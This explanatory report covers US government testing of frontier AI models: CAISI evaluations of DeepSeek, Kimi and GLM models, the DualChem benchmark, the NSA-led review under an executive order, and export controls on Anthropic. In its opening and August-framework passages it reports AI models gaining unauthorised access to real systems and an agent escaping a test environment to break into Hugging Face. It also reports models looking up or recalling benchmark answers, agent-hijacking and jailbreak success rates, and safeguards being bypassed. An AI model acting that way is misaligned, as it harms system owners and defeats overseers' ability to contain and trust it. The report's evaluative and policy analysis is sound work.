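In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, including internet access, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. It also planned to bring together national institutes, independent testers and other developers to work on common practices. UK AISI identified the missing instructions as a possible cause, and Irregular began writing a guide to running such tests safely. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models gained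 unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR. In August it raised its risk estimate for unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity testing.

More isolation would make such tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Secure test environments also take money and staff, and CAISI has little of either.

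### DualChem and the problem of familiar questions

Memorised answers, already a concern in the 2024 hacking tests, can also distort a score. OpenAI saw this with Astra on a public hacking benchmark, when the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of one remedy with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other partners. The trial put a small Gemini model and a confidential set of questions into a cryptographically protected environment, so that nobody could use the questions to prepare later models.

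CAISI, which had by then become CAISSI, took a simpler approach with a new chemistry test and kept the questions private. Scale AI published the results of the test, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. DualChem is the first benchmark from their partnership, which began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership is a formal cooperative research and development agreement, which NIST did not use with OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale brought experience of building tests, and the government chose chemistry as the subject.

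DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous, because the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, which models can learn to refuse fairly easily. DualChem is meant to measure how much a model could help a novice and where its safeguards are lacking.

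Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Their assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

Many people who ask such questions are students or working chemists, so answering is not always a mistake. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern, which is the more worrying result. A developer could not correct this just by making its model more cautious, because the model would then refuse more chemists without necessarily refusing the most dangerous requests.

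## What can the government test without a company's consent?

Anyone, including a government office, can test a publicly available model without the developer's permission. In October 2026, for example, the security company Irregular published its tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

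How far the tests can go depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. A tester with an ordinary customer account faces the same filters as other customers, and the company can close the account if it looks like an attacker's. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that the weights of an open-weight model are free to download, use and modify. Testers can therefore run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't watch them, block them or change the model partway through.

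Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI could carry out its 2025 instruction to study adversaries' systems without signing agreements with those companies. But it usually had to wait until the weights were public, when anyone else could download them too.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first big evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Staff used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

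The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. NIST described the lead as largest in hacking and software engineering, at "over 20% more tasks". CAISI printed many of the scores that December, when it evaluated another Chinese model:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Best American model | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7% | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.2% |
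| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) | 49.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8% | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3% | 86.9% (GPT-5) | 71.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0% | 90.2% (Opus 4) | 85.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6% | 91.9% (GPT-5) | 72.9% |

The hacking gap is large. NIST reported three instances in which GPT-5 looked up Cybench answers online, which may have inflated its score. But Cybench has 40 challenges, so even three wrongly credited ones would account for only 7.5 points of a lead of more than 33.

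NIST reported that one American model could match V3.1's performance at 35 per cent lower cost on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

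CAISI also tested political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

### What "four times as many" means

To measure political content, CAISI asked the models sensitive questions and checked their answers against a list of Party talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of those points that its answers agreed with.

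*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3 per cent. Using 3 per cent for the American models, the ratio in Chinese is four, which fits the headline. In English it is only about two, and the gap is two or three percentage points. The English figures would be more useful than the headline to an American company choosing a model for English-speaking customers.

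The result also depends on which questions the testers ask. When CAISI later used a larger set of questions and talking points, R1-0528 agreed with roughly 26 per cent of the points in Chinese. CAISI warned against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones, and the size of the change shows why. Neither percentage measures how often the model repeats propaganda in general.

The jailbreak rates of 94 and 8 per cent also give a ratio of about 12, but they differ by 86 percentage points, which clearly matters. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because "12 times" alone doesn't show the size of the gap, which could be 60 per cent against 5 or 12 per cent against 1. The ratio is also weak evidence of whether the American models were safe. In a later hijacking contest, attackers succeeded at least once against all 13 frontier models tested, according to NIST.

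### Later models and the length of the lag

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that required a series of actions, though CAISI did not say how many months behind it was.

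It did give one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026 and put about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the theory of school examinations, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. CAISI (2026) assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

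The lag is the time since an American model reached a similar level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. But this lag is an average over very different results. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and was not far behind in science. On CAISI's private software test, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. In hacking, it scored 32 per cent, estimated from a subset of the tasks, compared with 71 for GPT-5.5. For anyone worried about cyberattacks, the hacking scores matter much more than the average.

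CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That makes the lag about six months overall and four months in hacking. In July, UK AISI similarly estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months.

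| Chinese model | Tested | Closest American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | None given | Not estimated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | GPT-5.2 overall, Opus 4.6 in hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None given | Not estimated |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, seemed to some observers to close the gap with American models. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test that found Kimi K3's hacking ability "significantly below" that of the best recent models. It scored 32 per cent on a benchmark in which models try to exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The top American models, which the institutes did not name,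 averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Kimi K3 still had dangerous cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network in one of ten attempts, matching GPT-5.5's result on the same test. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

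### Objections to the comparisons

The choice of reference model can change the result. In its headline, NIST compared V3.1 with the best American model on each benchmark, and the best ones were closed. gpt-oss, the American model that users could download like V3.1, beat V3.1 on the two hacking benchmarks in CAISI's table and lost to it on the other six. DeepSeek's model therefore often performed better for someone who wanted to run a model on their own computers, which is hard to tell from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comment that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

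Critics also attacked the cost comparison. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, objected that CAISI had used API prices although users can run DeepSeek's models themselves, and had left out newer DeepSeek models at less than half the price. The complaint about newer models is a fair warning that such figures quickly go out of date, but any evaluation needs a cutoff date. The objection to API prices is weaker, because users who run a large model themselves have to pay for expensive hardware and electricity.

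A more serious problem is that CAISI tested the two countries' models in different forms. It ran the Chinese weights on its own servers and reached the American models through APIs. In the 2026 safeguard tests, the closed American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, while the Chinese models had only whatever safeguards were in their weights. CAISI acknowledged that testing through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security. The comparison is right for a business that plans to download a model and run it without adding filters, but for somebody who uses DeepSeek's own app, it could make the model look better or worse than it is.

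There are also political reasons to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluations. Lutnick said the 2025 evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mission includes promoting American AI, so it had an interest in the result. Its publication record is a better reason for suspicion than Lutnick's language, because it published the weaknesses of Chinese models at length and very little about American ones. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a month after officials had told it to pause public reports on model reviews, so either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models.

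### Why the work was still useful

The evidence that CAISI skewed its results for political reasons is weak, since several results favored the Chinese companies. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price, on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards.

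Outside testing also let CAISI correct DeepSeek's claims about its own model. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but by CAISI's figures the gap was eight months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of these used questions that were not public, so V4 Pro was less likely to have memorised the answers. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's result on a science benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly.

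Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 included nothing on hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards, so a company deciding whether to build on the model could not have learned about these from Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build a working exploit when the request stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

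Z.ai could respond to such a finding by training a safer successor, but it could not recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. CAISI pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. CAISI's safeguard results therefore show only how easy a model is to misuse through prompts.

### What remains out of reach

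Even a short delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights limits what outsiders can test. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 days before its weights were released. They could run only some of their hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on one benchmark. In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected partners had access in the meantime, but CAISI had no right to it.

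Outsiders cannot test a model before its developer announces it, and they may not know it exists. The same is true of a model that a company uses only for its own research. Such a model could write the company's code or help train its successor for months, and CAISI's staff could not determine its capabilities, however skilled they were.

A developer's internal defences are also hidden from outside testers. They can see that a closed model refused a request, but often can't tell whether the model or a separate filter stopped it, or how close the attack came to working. In Anthropic's case, government testers could see this only after the company shared its classifiers' live scores. Outsiders also can't see how a company monitors its staff's use of a model, or how well it guards the weights against theft.

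Even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models depended partly on companies' consent, because they compared those models with American ones. To measure the full hacking ability of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, CAISI used versions with their outer safeguards disabled, which the public cannot get. With only an ordinary customer's access, CAISI could still have measured the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but its estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trailed the American models would have been much less accurate.

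## Who has tested frontier models for the government since June 2026, and what is published?

Since June 2026 two federal offices have had the job of testing American frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified review of the models' hacking ability. CAISI, renamed CAISSI that autumn, still has its own testing agreements with the companies. Neither appears to have published a review of an American model since President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

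### How Executive Order 14409 works

Most of the order concerns defending computer systems against hackers who use AI. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave 60 days to the Treasury, the defence department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to set up a review. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the review works like this:

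1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
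5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order contains no criteria for choosing the partners, and it leaves the threshold for a covered model to the classified process. A developer therefore can't tell from public information whether its model is likely to be covered.

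The 30 days count back from a model's release to partners, which may come well before its public release. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October could let government testers in from 1 September. The order sets no minimum. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If testers got all 30 days, that would still be generous compared with the week the nonprofit SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

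The order seems to omit a step. Someone has to run the benchmark on a model to determine whether it passes the threshold and is therefore covered, but the order provides for government access only to models that are already covered. A company's staff could hardly run a classified test without security clearances. CAISI's May 2026 agreements, which allow classified testing, could fill this gap, though no public document connects them with the order.

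Taking part is voluntary, and section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. The order contains no instructions for what to do if testers find something alarming. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its own result.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service identified several possible gaps in coverage: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Participating companies may get closer help with security, but they may also face more probing questions about their training data and their own test results.

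The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at helping people make pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

### Where the order left CAISI

The order gave CAISI no task by name. The three departments consult NIST's director when they design the review, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST's director about covered models. BGR noted that the signed version of the order added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials consulted on the review.

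CAISI was already testing unreleased models under the Trump administration before the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, overlooks this when it calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". Some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

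Testing hacking ability had been a large part of the institute's work since 2024, so they had a point. But the overlap was partial, because CAISI's mission was to lead *unclassified* tests, while the NSA knows how government hackers work and can build classified tasks from that knowledge. The two had worked together before, when NSA specialists read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts. The order could have built on that by having CAISI run the tests and the NSA supply the classified tasks. Instead it put the NSA in charge and did not specify how the two would divide the work.

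Three days later, on 5 June, Trump expanded the NSA's role again. He signed a national security memorandum directing the NSA, the defence and energy departments and the director of national intelligence to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service noted that this help could include joint testing.

### One office sets the standard and applies it

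In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

If the benchmark has many tasks about attacking websites but few about attacking the control systems of power stations, a model that is unusually good at the second kind of attack could score below the threshold and escape review. Outsiders would be the most likely to notice this imbalance, but under this arrangement none of them can see the benchmark.

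The order's wording is more ambiguous than the objection suggests. "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, to the decision on each model, or to both. A later clause says only that "the Federal Government" determines whether a particular model qualifies. The detailed framework presumably specifies who decides, but it is secret. Liu's reading is still the most natural one, because the order names no other official to decide whether a model qualifies.

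Liu proposed using federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are laboratories that universities and nonprofits run for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in roughly this way, with outside assessors examining a service before officials authorise it.

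The proposal would probably catch some technical errors, but it would add less independence than it seems to. The centres Liu named work under defence department contracts and already have relationships with the agencies running the review, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Another assessor would also need time, which is scarce in a 30-day window.

Liu's second complaint, about trusted partners, is harder to answer. An organisation that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can use that time to fix its own systems and learn to use the model. Without published criteria, an excluded company cannot tell whether it was unsuitable or merely out of favour. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Publishing these criteria seems unlikely to help an attacker.

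### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. If its tasks were public, models could solve them from memory. If the threshold were public, a company that wanted to avoid review could adjust a model to score just below it. Tasks based on the NSA's methods could also expose those methods or reveal unpatched flaws.

Publishing test results can also be dangerous, because criminals would learn from a report that a model is good at breaking a particular kind of system which model to steal or jailbreak. According to the Journal, officials halted CAISI's reports amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

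These arguments support keeping the tasks, the threshold and the most detailed results secret. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of models reviewed, the companies taking part or the length of each review, and they don't justify keeping the rules for the review secret.

Secrecy also creates security risks. A hospital or water company that doesn't know how capable the newest models are can't judge how urgently it needs to replace old software. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

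### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented it. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

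Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", but she didn't explain why one government body had to stop publishing.

The pause in reports continued after August, at least for American models. The administration finished the framework for the review that month, so a pause tied to putting the order into effect might have ended then. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. No public answer seems to have followed.

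The centre has published some work since June, so the same story's opening claim that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The items on NIST's list include an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, an item on GLM-5.3 and two pieces of guidance. The halt therefore seems to have applied to American models but not to Chinese ones.

This difference is hard to reconcile with the security argument. The Kimi K3 assessment described the hacking ability and weak safeguards of a model that anyone would soon be able to download. That information could be more useful to a criminal than a similar report on a closed model, whose developer can add filters and ban accounts. A fair reply is that the public needs a warning about an open-weight model because nobody can recall it, whereas a closed model's developer can fix problems quietly. That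 justifies delaying a report on a closed model until after the repair, but not withholding it indefinitely.

CAISI had published no long report on an American model after the one on o1, so the halt mostly prevented reports that might have come later.

The Associated Press compared the situation with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The comparison is imperfect because AI test results might help someone attack a bank, which crash data wouldn't do. Still, a company choosing between two American models has no recent government report to consult, whereas car buyers can look up crash-test results.

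### The framework of August 2026

The order set a deadline of 1 August for designing the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) added that the White House had not disclosed when companies would start using the framework.

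The announcement came days after Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. OpenAI had also reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Trump had ordered the framework in June and the administration finished it on schedule, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, so it was not a response to these breaches. It also might not have prevented them. They happened while companies were testing their models, and a government review that starts shortly before release may come too late to stop an accident during earlier testing. Measuring a model's hacking ability also doesn't show whether a company's test environment is secure.

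The companies learned more about the framework than the public did. OpenAI's Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting on 4 August, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Protect Democracy's lawsuit has produced little beyond redacted pages, and in November the administration was still refusing to release key documents, as The Information reported. Outsiders therefore know the outline in the June order but not the procedure companies have been asked to follow.

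It isn't publicly known whether the NSA has designated any model as a covered frontier model, or which developers have submitted a model. The finished framework is good evidence that a review process was ready to use, but weak evidence of how much testing has happened.

### Britain kept publishing

UK AISI has been more open than CAISI over the same period. In July 2026 it published its estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking, and it released the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with CAISI. Its earlier hacking results for GPT-5.5, an American model, are also public and far more detailed than CAISI's.

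The British results show that a government can publish how capable a model is without publishing the tasks. A success rate on a simulated attack helps a company's security staff without giving attackers instructions. The NSA could presumably release such scores for at least some models, though it may worry more than UK AISI does about revealing what it knows.

The contrast is limited, because UK AISI withheld its biology findings in 2024 and developers published some of its later findings. In September, the White House wanted American officials to see new models first. If they do, a slow American review would also leave UK AISI less time to test the models before release.

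### Directors, money and the third name

CAISI went through 2026 without stable leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST, the national measurement laboratory, was also CAISI's acting director. Holding both jobs leaves limited time to negotiate with OpenAI or recruit testers. The Associated Press also reported that staff had left.

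The office receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's figure of about $15 million included loan money. The regular budget is no larger than the maximum Congress set in 2024, although the office has taken on much more work since.

The June order relies on existing appropriations for the wider review. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the technical work would get or which organisations should do it.

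OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. It said in 2024 that it preferred testing at the national level, and companies probably find a technical office they know well easier to deal with than a secret process whose rules few people have seen.

CAISI changed its name during this period, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, titled *Super intelligence*, went online in 2017 and was last modified on 30 September 2026. By 16 October the office was publishing as CAISSI. The NSA's AI Security Center also became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

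### Reporting to the White House

CAISI formally reports to NIST's director and, through NIST, to the Commerce Secretary. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story did not name the office.

The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI. In its statement, it pointed instead to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and to the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced this task force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The evidence for the new arrangement is therefore two unnamed sources and the lack of a reported denial.

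Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

The White House already had considerable control over the office, as Burns's removal and the halt to public reports had shown. An informal reporting line could add influence over everyday work, such as which models to test first or how to word a finding. It might also leave fewer records for Congress to examine than a formal order would.

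Political pressure could also work against the companies. Given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, an official could want a company's model to look more dangerous than it was.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the reviews of American models are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had. Publishing the results, even months late, would make this much easier to check.

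Other people argue that working closer to Trump could give the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is fairly strong, because NIST has only a consulting role under the June order and CAISI was only marginally involved in that month's decision to block two Anthropic models through export controls. Testers who report directly to the White House might have more influence over such decisions.

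More funding is less likely, because Congress sets NIST's budget. The White House can ask for more and can sometimes find smaller sums elsewhere, but it cannot on its own give CAISI as much as Britain spends.

### What CAISSI still does

CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and unclassified tests under the June order. The NSA's benchmark includes nothing equivalent to CAISI's work on biology and chemistry.

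| Work | Who leads it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Classified hacking benchmark and threshold | NSA | No scores, threshold or list of models |
| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, defence and homeland security departments | The June order and heavily redacted documents |
| Tests under agreements with American developers | CAISSI | No reviews since June |
| Tests of Chinese models | CAISSI, once jointly with UK AISI | Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an item on GLM-5.3 |
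| Chemistry benchmark, DualChem | Scale AI with CAISSI | Overall results for about 30 models |
| Guidance on incidents | CAISSI, NSA and CISA | Full text |
| Guidance on measuring uplift | CAISSI | Draft for comment |

Some findings can still reach the public through a partner, as when Scale AI published the results of the DualChem benchmark. The benchmark is meant to help federal agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop.

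CAISI's most important publication of the autumn, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it, so the definition excludes agents that a hacker has hijacked.

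Under the practices, a developer should install technical controls and prepare its staff before a test. During the test, it should watch for unexpected activity and make sure the monitoring is reliable and secure. If an agent misbehaves, staff should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down and check the containment before letting agents resume work. They should then coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

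This is sensible advice after the summer's accidents. But all of it is voluntary, including the advice to notify the government, so it could not be enforced against a company that failed to do so.

Sixteen months after Lutnick left loss of human control off CAISI's list of priorities, CAISI was writing guidance on that risk with the NSA. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance as joint work, which suggests that the two offices cooperate even though the order gave one of them the leading role in testing.

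On 24 November CAISSI published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system. The public can comment until 22 February 2027. The draft addresses a need that the institute identified in its report on o1, before both renamings. Good methods would help companies and private testers even if CAISSI never published another result of its own.

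Earlier in 2026, CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. CAISI's findings could therefore affect purchases, since an agency can refuse to buy a model that does badly.

NIST itself announced a separate testing programme in July. Bennet (2026) writes in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that it compares how well AI models perform in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST supplies exclusive data for grading the models. Developers should find it harder to prepare a model for such data than for a public benchmark. But the programme measures whether models are good at useful work, so a high score in genomics would not show whether a model's safeguards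 can stop someone from misusing that ability.

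## What could the federal government compel without a new law?

No statute required developers to submit their models to CAISI or to the NSA's classified review. But existing laws on defence production and exports gave the president some power over AI companies, and both Biden and Trump used them. Biden's Commerce Department made developers report on the models they were training. In June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and after that the administration could get a lot from developers just by asking.

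### The duty to report large training runs

The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law best known for letting the government have its orders filled before a factory's other orders. For AI, the Commerce Department relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information from companies, for example to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

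The order covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, dual-use foundation models. They had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they guarded against theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.

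The department began demanding reports in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The bureau asked for public comments, which let companies object to the threshold. It never issued a final rule, and the reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

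Section 705 let the government demand information from companies, but not test a model or delay its release. A company that did little red-teaming would have had few results to report. Some critics also doubted that a law on defence production could support routine reporting about commercial software, and no court settled the point. Even so, the reporting rule was the closest the federal government came to requiring frontier developers in general to disclose their safety tests. A later president could revive it without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the Act.

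### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

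The department had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Breaking a licence requirement can bring heavy fines or prison, so Anthropic could hardly ignore the letter while disputing it.

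### What set it off

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the findings were.

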